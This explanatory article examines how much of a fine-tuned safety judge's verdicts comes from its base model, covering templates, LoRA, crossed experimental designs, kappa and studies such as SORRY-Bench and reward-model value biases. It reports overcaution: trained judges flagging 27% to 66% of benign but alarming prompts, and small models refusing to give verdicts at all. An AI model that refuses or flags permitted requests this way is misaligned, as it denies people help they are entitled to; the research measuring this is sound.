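# How much of a fine-tuned safety judge's verdicts come from its base model

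## What is a fine-tuned safety judge, and what might it take from its base model?

A safety judge is a model that labels text, usually a chatbot prompt or response, as safe or unsafe. Companies use judges to filter live traffic, and researchers use them to count how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Judges that filter live traffic are commonly called guard models. To make a judge, a developer usually takes a general language model and trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on thousands of examples with safety labels.

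The base model is the checkpoint from which this further training starts. Its earlier training text will have included a good deal about weapons, fraud and self-harm, and about what people think of them. So when the finished judge flags a prompt, the verdict may come from the safety labels, from what the base model had already learned, or both. The source matters to anyone who writes their own definition of harm and expects the judge to apply it.

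### From prompt to verdict

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge of the same name and includes the example prompt "How to kill a Python process?" Killing a process means stopping a running program, so the request is harmless, but its wording is close to a violent request's.

Software first pastes the prompt into a template. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's judge of the same name, whose template has four parts: an instruction to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation itself, and the required form of the answer. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the violated categories. WildGuard instead answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal,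 and whether the response is harmful.

A tokenizer then cuts the filled template into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, according to *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026). Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "kill" cannot reflect "Python process", which comes later in the sentence. The last token's vector can include information from the whole template. The verdict depends on this vector's value after the final layer, which is the activation *h*.

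The model holds an output vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary, and the score of a token is the dot product of *u* with *h*. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the two words that matter here, this gives

log [ p(unsafe) / p(safe) ] = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · h

so the whole computation comes down to how far *h* lies along one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Python prompt gets a score of 2 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe". Between the two words, "unsafe" then has a probability of about 0.27. An operator who blocks at 0.5 lets the prompt through, and a more cautious one who blocks at 0.2 does not. Llama Guard allows this kind of adjustment because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in its vocabulary, which means that an operator can read the score straight from the probability of the first token.

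A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on where the line between safe and unsafe falls. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge from Alibaba's Qwen Team with a third label, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe or as safe. For the version with 4 billion parameters, counting it as safe lowers F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) from 90.8 to 76.3 on prompts from the Aegis dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the same change raises F1 from 68.3 to 80.7. The model is the same in both cases, but the boundary of harm differs between the two datasets.

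Some judges use a classification head instead of writing a verdict. The head is a small new layer that maps *h* directly to one score per label. Qwen3Guard has one version that writes its verdict and another that uses heads to score a response token by token while the chatbot is still producing it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) explains what each form requires of the base model. With a head, the base model only has to make safe and unsafe prompts separable, because the new layer can learn whichever direction separates them. A written verdict adds no new layer, so training has to move *h* until the existing output vectors produce the right word.

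In experiments with 400-million-parameter models, Alderete and colleagues found that switching from a head to a written verdict changed balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones) by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero with their experimental design. They had expected the written verdict to be harder to learn with low-rank training.

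### What training adds to the weights

Fine-tuning runs labelled examples through the model and nudges its weights so that the correct verdict becomes more probable. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are the only parts that training changes, r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the size of the addition. Behind this lies a hypothesis, which He, Ye and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, that the weight changes a model needs during fine-tuning have a low intrinsic rank, so that a thin product can approximate them.

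A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16. That makes 65,536 numbers each and 131,072 together, about 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 outputs. The rank limits how many independent directions the matrix can change in, but not how far it can move along them.

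Rank 16 is common among recent judges. LR-Guard (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026) uses it, as do *SentGuard* (2026), which checks responses sentence by sentence, and *IndicGuard* (2026), a judge for Indian languages.

Training normally starts with B set to zero, which makes BA zero, so the adapted model initially computes exactly what the base model does. Training on the labels then modifies the model from that starting point. Full fine-tuning also starts from W but adjusts far more weights.

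### What "prior" can mean

The base model's prior is what it brings to judging: its internal features, the verdicts it would give without fine-tuning, and the way it generalizes from fine-tuning to unfamiliar cases. A model can have one of these without the others.

Features are patterns in a model's activations, *h*. Harmful and harmless prompts may already produce different activations in a model that nobody has trained as a judge. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe. They run labelled texts through the model, store the activations, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the sign of w · h + b predicts the label, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe also works on new texts, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell harmful texts from harmless ones, but this doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

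The untrained verdict is the answer a base model gives when asked to judge without any judge training. Inan and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B, the base model of Llama Guard, and got only malformed output, so they recorded its score as zero. Alderete and colleagues avoided the formatting problem by comparing the model's scores for the two label words. Their untrained 400-million-parameter models reached balanced accuracies of 51.5% and 48.0%, where chance is 50%. Ministral 3 8B Instruct is about twenty times larger, and its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. It scored between 76.8% and 78.9% with a prompt and no judge training. Only some base models, therefore, give usable verdicts before judge training. However, a malformed answer is weak evidence about a model's features, because the model may separate harmful from harmless text internally but fail to answer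 in the requested words.

Generalisation is the hardest of these to see. Training labels cover a limited set of cases, and the judge has to extrapolate to everything else. Alderete and colleagues trained their models on 29,095 prompts, and all of them beat the prompted 8B model's written verdicts on test prompts from the same dataset. But on 15,000 benign prompts that look harmful, the trained models flagged between 27% and 66%, while the 8B model flagged between 2% and 3%. A new threshold would not have made the models with a classification head match the 8B model, because they also ranked prompts less accurately.

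The prior can't be credited with that whole gap, because the 8B model is also larger, belongs to another family and may have had the test prompts in its pretraining data. Unsafe examples also made up 59% of the training data, which could by itself make a judge quick to flag. The same experiment allows a cleaner comparison between two kinds of 400-million-parameter model, an encoder and a decoder. Their developers pretrained both on the same text, but with different objectives and different rules about which tokens can draw on which. After full fine-tuning on the same labels, with a classification head on each, they scored 84.6% and 80.8% on familiar prompts. On harmless but alarming prompts, the encoder flagged 27% and the decoder 53%. Since the labels were the same, this difference in behaviour traces back to the base models, though chance also plays a part. In some configurations, rerunning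 the same training with different random seeds produced a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points in this flagging rate.

### Where the prior comes from

For some judges, the prior comes from pretraining alone, the phase in which a model learns only to predict text. Llama Guard starts from the pretrained Llama-2-7B and WildGuard from Mistral-7B-v0.3. Llama Guard 3 starts from a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

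Many other judges, including SentGuard, LR-Guard and the verdict-writing version of Qwen3Guard, start from instruction-tuned checkpoints, which have had further training to follow requests and match human preferences. This training commonly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the "prior" of one of these judges may be largely a company's refusal policy. *CompanionSafe* (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, which was already a safety judge, to make a judge for AI companion apps. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) built on Gemma 2, a family that includes both pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

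Earlier safety training carries over to later fine-tuning. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama-2-7B on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts with its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to do about as well as Llama-2-7B did with all of it. The two models share their pretraining, so the advantage must come from Llama Guard's earlier fine-tuning on safety labels. Part of it may just be familiarity with the answer format.

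The labels can also carry a model's prior. The Qwen Team labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data by a vote among other Qwen models, and used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct errors. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check and relabel much of WildGuard's synthetic data, and found in an audit that GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of prompts. If Qwen3Guard agrees with its base model about a borderline case, the agreement may have come through the labels rather than the inherited weights, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

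### Steering and overriding

Fine-tuning can either steer or override a prior from the base model. It steers the prior when it keeps the base model's existing concept of harm but changes how much each part counts or the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict. It overrides the prior when the judge's verdicts follow the new labels even where those labels contradict the existing concept.

In the Qwen Team's preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the judge more permissive, and some borderline test items moved from unsafe to safe. This looks like steering, because a shifted cut-off would be enough to explain the result without a new idea of harm.

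Suppose a company wants its judge to block all requests about baking as well as the usual dangerous ones, and labels its training data accordingly. A judge that training has only steered and a judge whose prior the labels have overridden both answer "unsafe" to "How to make a bomb", so that verdict doesn't distinguish them. Given "How to make a cake", the steered judge answers "safe", because no part of its concept of harm applies to cakes, while the overridden judge answers "unsafe".

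In one example for Llama Guard, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot tells them to steal one from a zoo. Under the full policy, the reply is unsafe because it counts as criminal planning. Inan and colleagues also trained the judge on altered examples, deleting the violated category from the template and changing the label to "safe", so that it would learn to apply only the categories listed. Suppose the base model had a single scale of harm, with the theft advice at 0.9 and a racist insult at 0.7. If criminal planning is deleted and hate is still listed, the judge should pass the advice and flag the insult, but no threshold on that scale can do both. The labels would have to override the scale. If the base model instead represents crime and hatred as separate features, training only needs to reduce the weight on crime whenever that category is missing, which is steering.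 The two judges would give the same verdicts on both texts, so they could be distinguished only by examining the base model's features.

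## How can the base model's share of a verdict be measured?

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of a verdict comes from the base model. Suppose a base model labels 78% of test prompts correctly before judge training and 90% afterwards. We can't credit 78 points to the base model's prior and 12 to the safety labels, because the labels also covered the kinds of prompt that the base model already got right, and they might have taught the same verdicts to a model with no concept of harm. For example, the prior and the labels both classify a request for bomb instructions as harmful, so a correct verdict on that request could come from either.

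Accuracy also hides differences between judges. Two judges can each be right on 90% of prompts but wrong on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 20%. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines it as similar performance on every measure used to choose between models, with a difference in some other behaviour, and traces the idea to Breiman (2001). *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defined the form that matters for judges, in which competing models make conflicting predictions about the same case.

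Two judges fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data can disagree just because their random seeds differ. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the seed, which sets the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that did about as well as a published model. On average, two of these disagreed on 8.3% of texts, and 34% of texts got conflicting verdicts from at least one pair. So if two judges with different base models disagree on 8% of prompts, random seeds alone might explain it.

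### Crossing bases, labels and seeds

A crossed design separates the base model's influence from that of the training labels by training judges for every combination of the two. A researcher takes two base models and labels the same training prompts under two definitions of harm. Each of the four combinations gets at least two training runs with different seeds, which makes at least eight judges. All of them label the same test prompts, and the researcher compares the judges' verdicts in pairs. Disagreement between judges that differ only in seed is noise. Changing the base model as well as the seed shows the cross-base disagreement, and changing the label set while keeping the base model fixed shows the effect of the labels.

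Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds each. Across 32 biases, the resulting models grouped more tightly by pretrained model than by dataset. The same design would work for safety judges.

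Comparing judges that companies have already released is a poor way to measure the base model's share, because their training data also differs. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, found that judges built on Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than judges of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. But even two judges built on the same model, Qwen3-8B, had different amounts of training data, with 1.19 million and 2.80 million examples.

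In an invented example of the crossed design with 1,000 test prompts, judges that differ only in seed disagree on 40 (4%), judges with different base models on 110 (11%), and judges with different label sets on 200 (20%). The last two figures include seed noise because those judges also come from separate training runs. Subtracting the 4% leaves 7 percentage points for the base model and 16 for the labels.

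This subtraction has an exact meaning. For a given prompt, let *a* be the probability that a judge built on A flags it, over all possible seeds, and let *b* be the same probability for B. Two judges built on A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two built on B with probability 2b(1 − b), and one of each with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

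excess = (a − b)²

and the excess for the whole test set is the average of this over all prompts. A prompt that every A judge flags and no B judge flags contributes 1. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the prompt contributes only 0.04. The measure therefore gives most weight to prompts on which changing the base model reliably changes the verdict.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison, though not in safety. They pretrained BERT-Base, a small language model, ten times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times to judge how one sentence relates to another. Predictions differed on 8.5% of items when only the fine-tuning seed changed, and on 10.6% when the pretraining seed changed too. Changing the pretraining seed therefore added 2.1 points of disagreement, although overall accuracy had a standard deviation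 of only 0.2%.

Seed noise has to be measured separately for each task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. Pairs of runs gave the same answer on about 98% of items in a sentiment task but about 68% in a small causal-reasoning task.

The measured share also depends on the test prompts. Gomez and colleagues found that their classifiers tended to disagree more on texts that had divided human annotators. Suppose annotators were split on 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the invented example, and that these 200 account for 30 of the 40 disagreements between seeds, 100 of the 110 between base models and 90 of the 200 between label sets.

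| Prompts counted | Seeds | Base models | Label sets | Excess, base models | Excess, label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4% | 11% | 20% | 7 points | 16 points |
| 200 contested | 15% | 50% | 45% | 35 points | 30 points |
| 800 others | 1.25% | 1.25% | 13.75% | 0 points | 12.5 points |

Across all prompts, the labels have more than twice the effect of the base model. On contested prompts, the base model has slightly more effect than the labels. On the rest, the base model has no effect beyond seed noise, so a test set made up mostly of uncontested prompts, such as requests for bomb recipes and cake recipes, would make the choice of base model look irrelevant.

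### Correcting for chance

Disagreement rates also depend on how often judges flag anything. If two judges each flag 1% of prompts, they can't disagree on more than 2%, even if they never flag the same prompt. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges disagree on 11% of prompts and agree on the other 89%. If each flags 30% of prompts, they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.74. If each flags only 10%, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.39. With 1,000 prompts, the judges share 245 of their 300 flags in the first case but only 45 of their 100 in the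 second.

### Splitting the score

Another approach compares a judge with its own base model. The log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe" can serve as the score for both. For any prompt *x*,

judge score(x) = base score(x) + learned change(x)

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory behind this measurement. In one standard form of fine-tuning, the log-probability of an answer after training equals its log-probability before training, plus a scaled reward for that answer, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the equation for "safe" from the equation for "unsafe" removes the constant, so training changes the gap between the two log-probabilities by the scaled difference between the two rewards.

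However, Christian and colleagues also point out that, under mild conditions, any two models fit this form. Even a judge that retained nothing from its base model would fit it, because the learned change could cancel the base score. So fitting the equation doesn't prove that a judge inherited anything from its base model. It is more useful to test whether the base score helps predict the judge's score.

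The correlation between the base model's score and the judge's score over all prompts would be misleading, because both scores follow the human label. Suppose half the prompts are harmful. The base score averages 2 on harmful prompts and −2 on harmless ones, the judge's score averages 3 and −3, and each has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Even if the scores are uncorrelated within each group, their correlation over all prompts is 6/√(5 × 10) ≈ 0.85. Computing the correlation separately for harmful and harmless prompts removes this effect and gives zero in this example.

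A simpler way to control for the human label is to check whether the judge repeats its base model's mistakes. When both are wrong about a prompt, they have given the same verdict, and the human label can't be the reason. Some overlap will still occur by chance, so *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrected for it by applying Cohen's kappa to whether two classifiers were right or wrong on each item, a measure called error consistency. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that without this correction, the overlap mostly reflects how accurate the two models are.

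Suppose the base model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 prompts, the judge is wrong on 100, and both are wrong on 50. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 20. Both are right on 750 prompts, so they agree on 80% of prompts, against 74% expected by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets kappa using a simple model in which one classifier sometimes copies the other and otherwise answers independently. In that model, kappa equals the probability of copying. But kappa still depends on the two classifiers' accuracies. In this example, it could not exceed 0.62 even if the base model shared all of the judge's errors. Kappa is undefined if neither the judge nor the base model makes any errors.

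Shared errors can also come from wrong labels or from prompts that are hard for any model. In the crossed design, difficulty alone can't explain the pattern if judges built on A repeat A's errors more often than B's, and judges built on B repeat B's errors more often than A's.

### What a comparison of base models misses

Cross-base disagreement detects only the part of the prior that differs between base models. Suppose both A and B have learned from web text that questions about drug doses are dangerous, and neither label set includes any such questions. All eight judges then flag a nurse's question about a dose. Every verdict comes from the prior, but the judges all agree, so *a* and *b* in the formula are both 1 and the excess is 0.

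This probably happens often. Ganesh and colleagues describe how developers who follow the same conventions end up with models that behave alike, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. The 7 points in the invented example are therefore closer to a minimum for the base model's influence than to an estimate of all of it. More seeds would make the figure more precise but would not reveal what the base models share.

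The comparison of label sets has the same weakness. If both sets mark bomb-making as unsafe, they produce no disagreement about bombs. The researcher also chooses how much the two definitions differ, and a bigger difference produces a larger excess. So the ratio of 16 to 7 describes only those pairs of base models and label sets, and changing either pair could reverse it.

### What else changes with the base model

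Swapping a judge's base model can change the judge's size as well as what it classifies as harmful. *TRACE* found that within a family of judges, those with larger base models were consistently better at detection. If base model A is much larger than base model B, some of the disagreement between their judges may come from B misreading the prompt.

Tokenizers also differ, so "unsafe" may be one token in one vocabulary and two in another, which makes first-token scores hard to compare. When Christian and colleagues compared Gemma and Llama models, they restricted their word analysis to words in both vocabularies.

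A and B can also differ in their earlier safety training. If A is instruction-tuned and B is only pretrained, attributing all of their disagreement to pretraining would be a mistake.

The learning rate is harder to deal with. Christian and colleagues used identical data and settings to train reward models, which score answers according to human preferences, from two base models, and still found differences in which values were rewarded. But a learning rate that suits one base model may leave another undertrained and therefore closer to its prior. Itzhak and colleagues instead searched for suitable learning rates and LoRA settings, and checked that their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tuned models' improvement on a general-knowledge test. This makes the results of training more comparable, but the training itself may differ between base models. An excess would be more convincing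 if it appeared under both approaches.

Comparing several pretraining runs of the same model, as Zhong and colleagues did, avoids most of these problems because the copies have the same size, tokenizer and training text. But the copies probably share more of their prior than unrelated models do, so the comparison misses more of it.

### Probes and counter-prior labels

Linear probes can help detect shared priors because probing doesn't depend on disagreement. If base models A and B both separate dose questions from other medical questions before judge training, a probe can find this separation in each of them, but it can't show whether the judge uses it.

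A more direct test uses counter-prior labels, which contradict the prior, as in the baking example. In the dose example, a researcher could label the questions as safe during training and then test the judge on new ones. If the judge still flags them, the prior has probably outweighed the training labels.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) ran a version of this test using instructions instead of training labels. When given a definition that made only ball sports unsafe, most judges adapted, but Llama Guard and Nemotron did significantly worse. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes checking both that verdicts change when a policy becomes stricter or more lenient and that they stay the same when only its wording changes. Without the second check, a judge that reacts to any edit could seem to be following the policy.

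Counter-prior labels show whether a judge follows its fine-tuning labels or its base model's prior when they conflict. The two agree on most ordinary prompts, so a judge that can learn to flag prompts about cakes may still rely on its prior when it flags prompts about bombs.

For the same reason, no single percentage can describe the base model's share. If either the prior or the labels alone would have made the judge flag the bomb request, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Where a share can be calculated, it depends on the inputs and on what the experiment varied. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) analysed how often 150 chat models failed to refuse. The pretraining run a model came from accounted for 31% of the variation between models on jailbreak prompts and 72% on harmless ones, with wide margins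 of error. All 150 models had the same safety training data, so neither figure measures the base model's influence relative to that of the labels.

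## Do judges trained on the same data disagree when their base models differ?

Judges trained on the same data do disagree when their base models differ, but published comparisons rarely show how much. The most careful experiment concerns reward models, which score the quality of chatbot responses. Several papers compare the same kind of safety judge trained on two or more base models, but they report each judge's accuracy or error rates, not how often the judges agree. Those figures still imply that, in most of the comparisons below, two of the judges disagree on at least 5% to 7% of test items.

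### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

A reward model has much the same structure as a safety judge with a classification head. It starts from a base model, reads a prompt and a response, and outputs one number. Developers use that number to train chatbots, by making high-scoring responses more likely. The training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and training adjusts the scores to fit

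P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of 2 points means that A should be the better response about 88% of the time. "Better" covers far more than safety, including accuracy, style and helpfulness.

Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models that ranked highly on the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. In earlier work on the same ten, the researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The base model explained about 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked the tokens. One developer had trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. The Gemma one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama one to variants of "Freedom".

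To test whether this result held beyond a single question, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question with small changes in wording, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times for each model would have taken too much computation, so for this test they scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary contains words for agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and words for communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends").

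When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This suggests that the rankings depended on the question, because a model that gave high scores to words like "love" regardless would have ranked them high both times. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. For bell-shaped distributions, a value drawn from the higher group is higher than one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal.

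The difference is clearer among the top answers, which have the most influence on a chatbot in training. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama reward model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The results were less clear for the second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher on both questions, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a difference in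 values.

Comparing these ten models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in training data and size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion, so some of the 27% of the variance may be due to size. Even if all of it came from the base model, most of the variance would remain unexplained.

### The difference already exists in the pretrained models

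To test whether the reward models inherited this difference from their base models, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B would answer each of the 54 questions with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing. The difference therefore existed before either company trained its model to follow instructions, so the companies' later training cannot be its only source.

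They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the words that most distinguish the two models. The obvious measure is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, but it gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where *p* is a token's probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. Suppose that "Freedom" has a probability of 0.02 under Gemma and 0.40 under Llama. Its score is 0.21 × 3.0 ≈ 0.63. A junk token might be a thousand times more probable under Llama and still have a probability of only one in a billion, in which case its score is practically zero.

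"Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens on the "greatest thing ever" question, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a piece of text formatting. The researchers then compared other sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap tended to grow with model size. Because the measure weights tokens by probability, part of that growth may only reflect larger models putting more of their probability on a single answer.

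### Training on identical preference data

The next experiment comes closer to the question about judges. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both (LoRA at rank 32, two passes through the data). The main run used Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question.

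The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then levelled off without closing. The two models grew closer in how they scored the words that moved most. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". By step 4,000 of about 9,600, both models' token rankings were close to final, with about 88% of token pairs already in their final order for the Llama model and 93% for the Gemma model.

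The researchers repeated the training on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The choice of dataset had little effect on the gap between the Llama and Gemma models. More data reduced the gap, but this took roughly 100,000 pairs, and many safety judges train on less than that. SORRY-Bench and SecureBreak, two safety datasets discussed below, have only a few thousand labelled examples each.

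A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did not fit this pattern. Reward models trained from it favoured communion words even more than the Gemma ones. The gap between Qwen and the other two did not narrow during training on Skywork and, if anything, widened. A gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. If enough data removed the effect of the base model's initial preferences, all three models should have been converging. Christian and colleagues describe this part of the work as exploratory, and it involves only one Qwen model.

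They also found a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That gap may reflect the group's training method as much as a durable prior from the base model. The method deliberately protects part of what the base model brings, by keeping its output layer and adding a penalty that preserves its ability to write text.

The measured preferences are not verdicts about harm, since a safety judge should pass both "love" and "freedom". These experiments didn't test whether such preferences affect safety verdicts, though a judge whose base model favours freedom might be more lenient about, say, an adult's plan to fast for a week.

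There is also a reason to expect a weaker effect in judges. Preference data consists mostly of ordinary requests and contains little about what the greatest thing in the world is, so the base model's answer can survive because the training examples don't address it. A separate test in the same paper supports this reading. To check their measure, Christian and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA to train Gemma 2 2B to answer with words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Training used only 360 prompt–answer pairs, repeated 50 times. The model then answered each of nine unseen, rephrased questions with one of the ten trained words, so the preference for "Love" was easy to replace when the training examples addressed it directly.

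The training settings may also have preserved more of the base model's influence. Every reward model that Christian and colleagues trained used LoRA, so their results can't show whether full fine-tuning would have closed the gap. Their learning rate was one-twentieth of the rate in the authority test, and smaller updates leave a model closer to where it started. The random seeds were fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the gap would vary by chance. However, the gap appeared with two datasets and several amounts of data, so it is less likely to be a fluke.

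### Safety judges trained on the same human labels

Before judge training, models from different families can disagree widely about safety. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* compared four models from different developers, instructed only by a prompt. Each pair gave the same verdict on between 63% and 88% of items. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for repairing the safety of fine-tuned models, a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model each judged about 280,000 responses. Each pair agreed on roughly 36% to 53% of them, and all three agreed on only 22%. Three judges choosing at random between two verdicts would all agree 25% of the time. But the three models also differ in size, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and some of the tasks were about whether an answer was correct, so different ideas of harm are only one possible cause of the disagreement.

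Training different base models on the same labels can remove much of the difference in their performance. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) needed a judge to decide whether a chatbot had fulfilled or refused an unsafe request. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses by hand. The team fine-tuned several models on 2,640 of these and tested them on the other 4,400. The results for three models of similar size are below, with kappa (agreement with the human labels, not between judges) multiplied by 100.

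| Base model | Kappa, before → after | Fulfilments recognised | Refusals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39 → 81 | 63.7% → 83.9% | 77.4% → 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54 → 81 | 49.3% → 93.4% | 97.5% → 91.1% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 54 → 81 | 96.3% → 90.0% | 69.3% → 93.0% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the three models' kappas from 15 points to half a point or less. The models' original leanings also disappeared. Mistral recognised only half of the fulfilments before training, the lowest share of the three, but recognised the most afterwards. If its untrained verdicts had strongly shaped the trained judge, it should have remained the most lenient.

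The starting figures exaggerate how much the models had to learn about the task. Small models often refused to give a verdict because the template contained an unsafe request, and Xie and colleagues counted these refusals as disagreement with the humans. Part of the effect of fine-tuning was to stop the refusals.

Two judges with equal kappas can still give different verdicts. When there are only two possible answers, judges disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If one judge is wrong on 10% of items and the other on 15%, they disagree on between 5% of items, if the second repeats all of the first one's mistakes, and 25%, if they share none.

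The same reasoning limits how often the Llama and Mistral judges could have disagreed. The Llama judge missed 16.1% of fulfilments and the Mistral judge missed 6.6%, so they disagreed on between 9.5% and 22.7% of fulfilments. For refusals, the range is 4.5% to 13.3%. About 30% of the labelled responses were fulfilments. If the test set had the same mix, the two judges disagreed on between 6% and 16% of all items, although both were about 92% accurate.

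Without several seeds for each base model, that disagreement could be mostly noise, because Gomez and colleagues measured 8.3% disagreement between seeds, which is within the same range.

Two features of this test also make it easy for the training labels to influence the verdicts more than the base model does. The training and test sets contain responses to the same 440 unsafe requests, so each judge had already seen labelled responses to every request in the test. And the judges had to decide whether the chatbot had complied, which requires less of an opinion about harm than deciding whether the request was dangerous. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a much older model with 110 million parameters, and it reached a kappa of 75, so a judge evidently doesn't need a modern base model to achieve most of the performance on this task.

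### Guard models that change only the base

Papers that introduce a guard model sometimes include a table in which only the base model varies. *CompanionSafe* trained its judge for AI companion apps from three base models, with the same data, LoRA settings and seed. *SecureBreak* (Arazzi, Kembu and Nocera, 2026) did the same with three models, using rank-8 LoRA and a dataset of 3,059 human-labelled chatbot responses. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on sequences of images that are harmless one by one but harmful in combination, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down.

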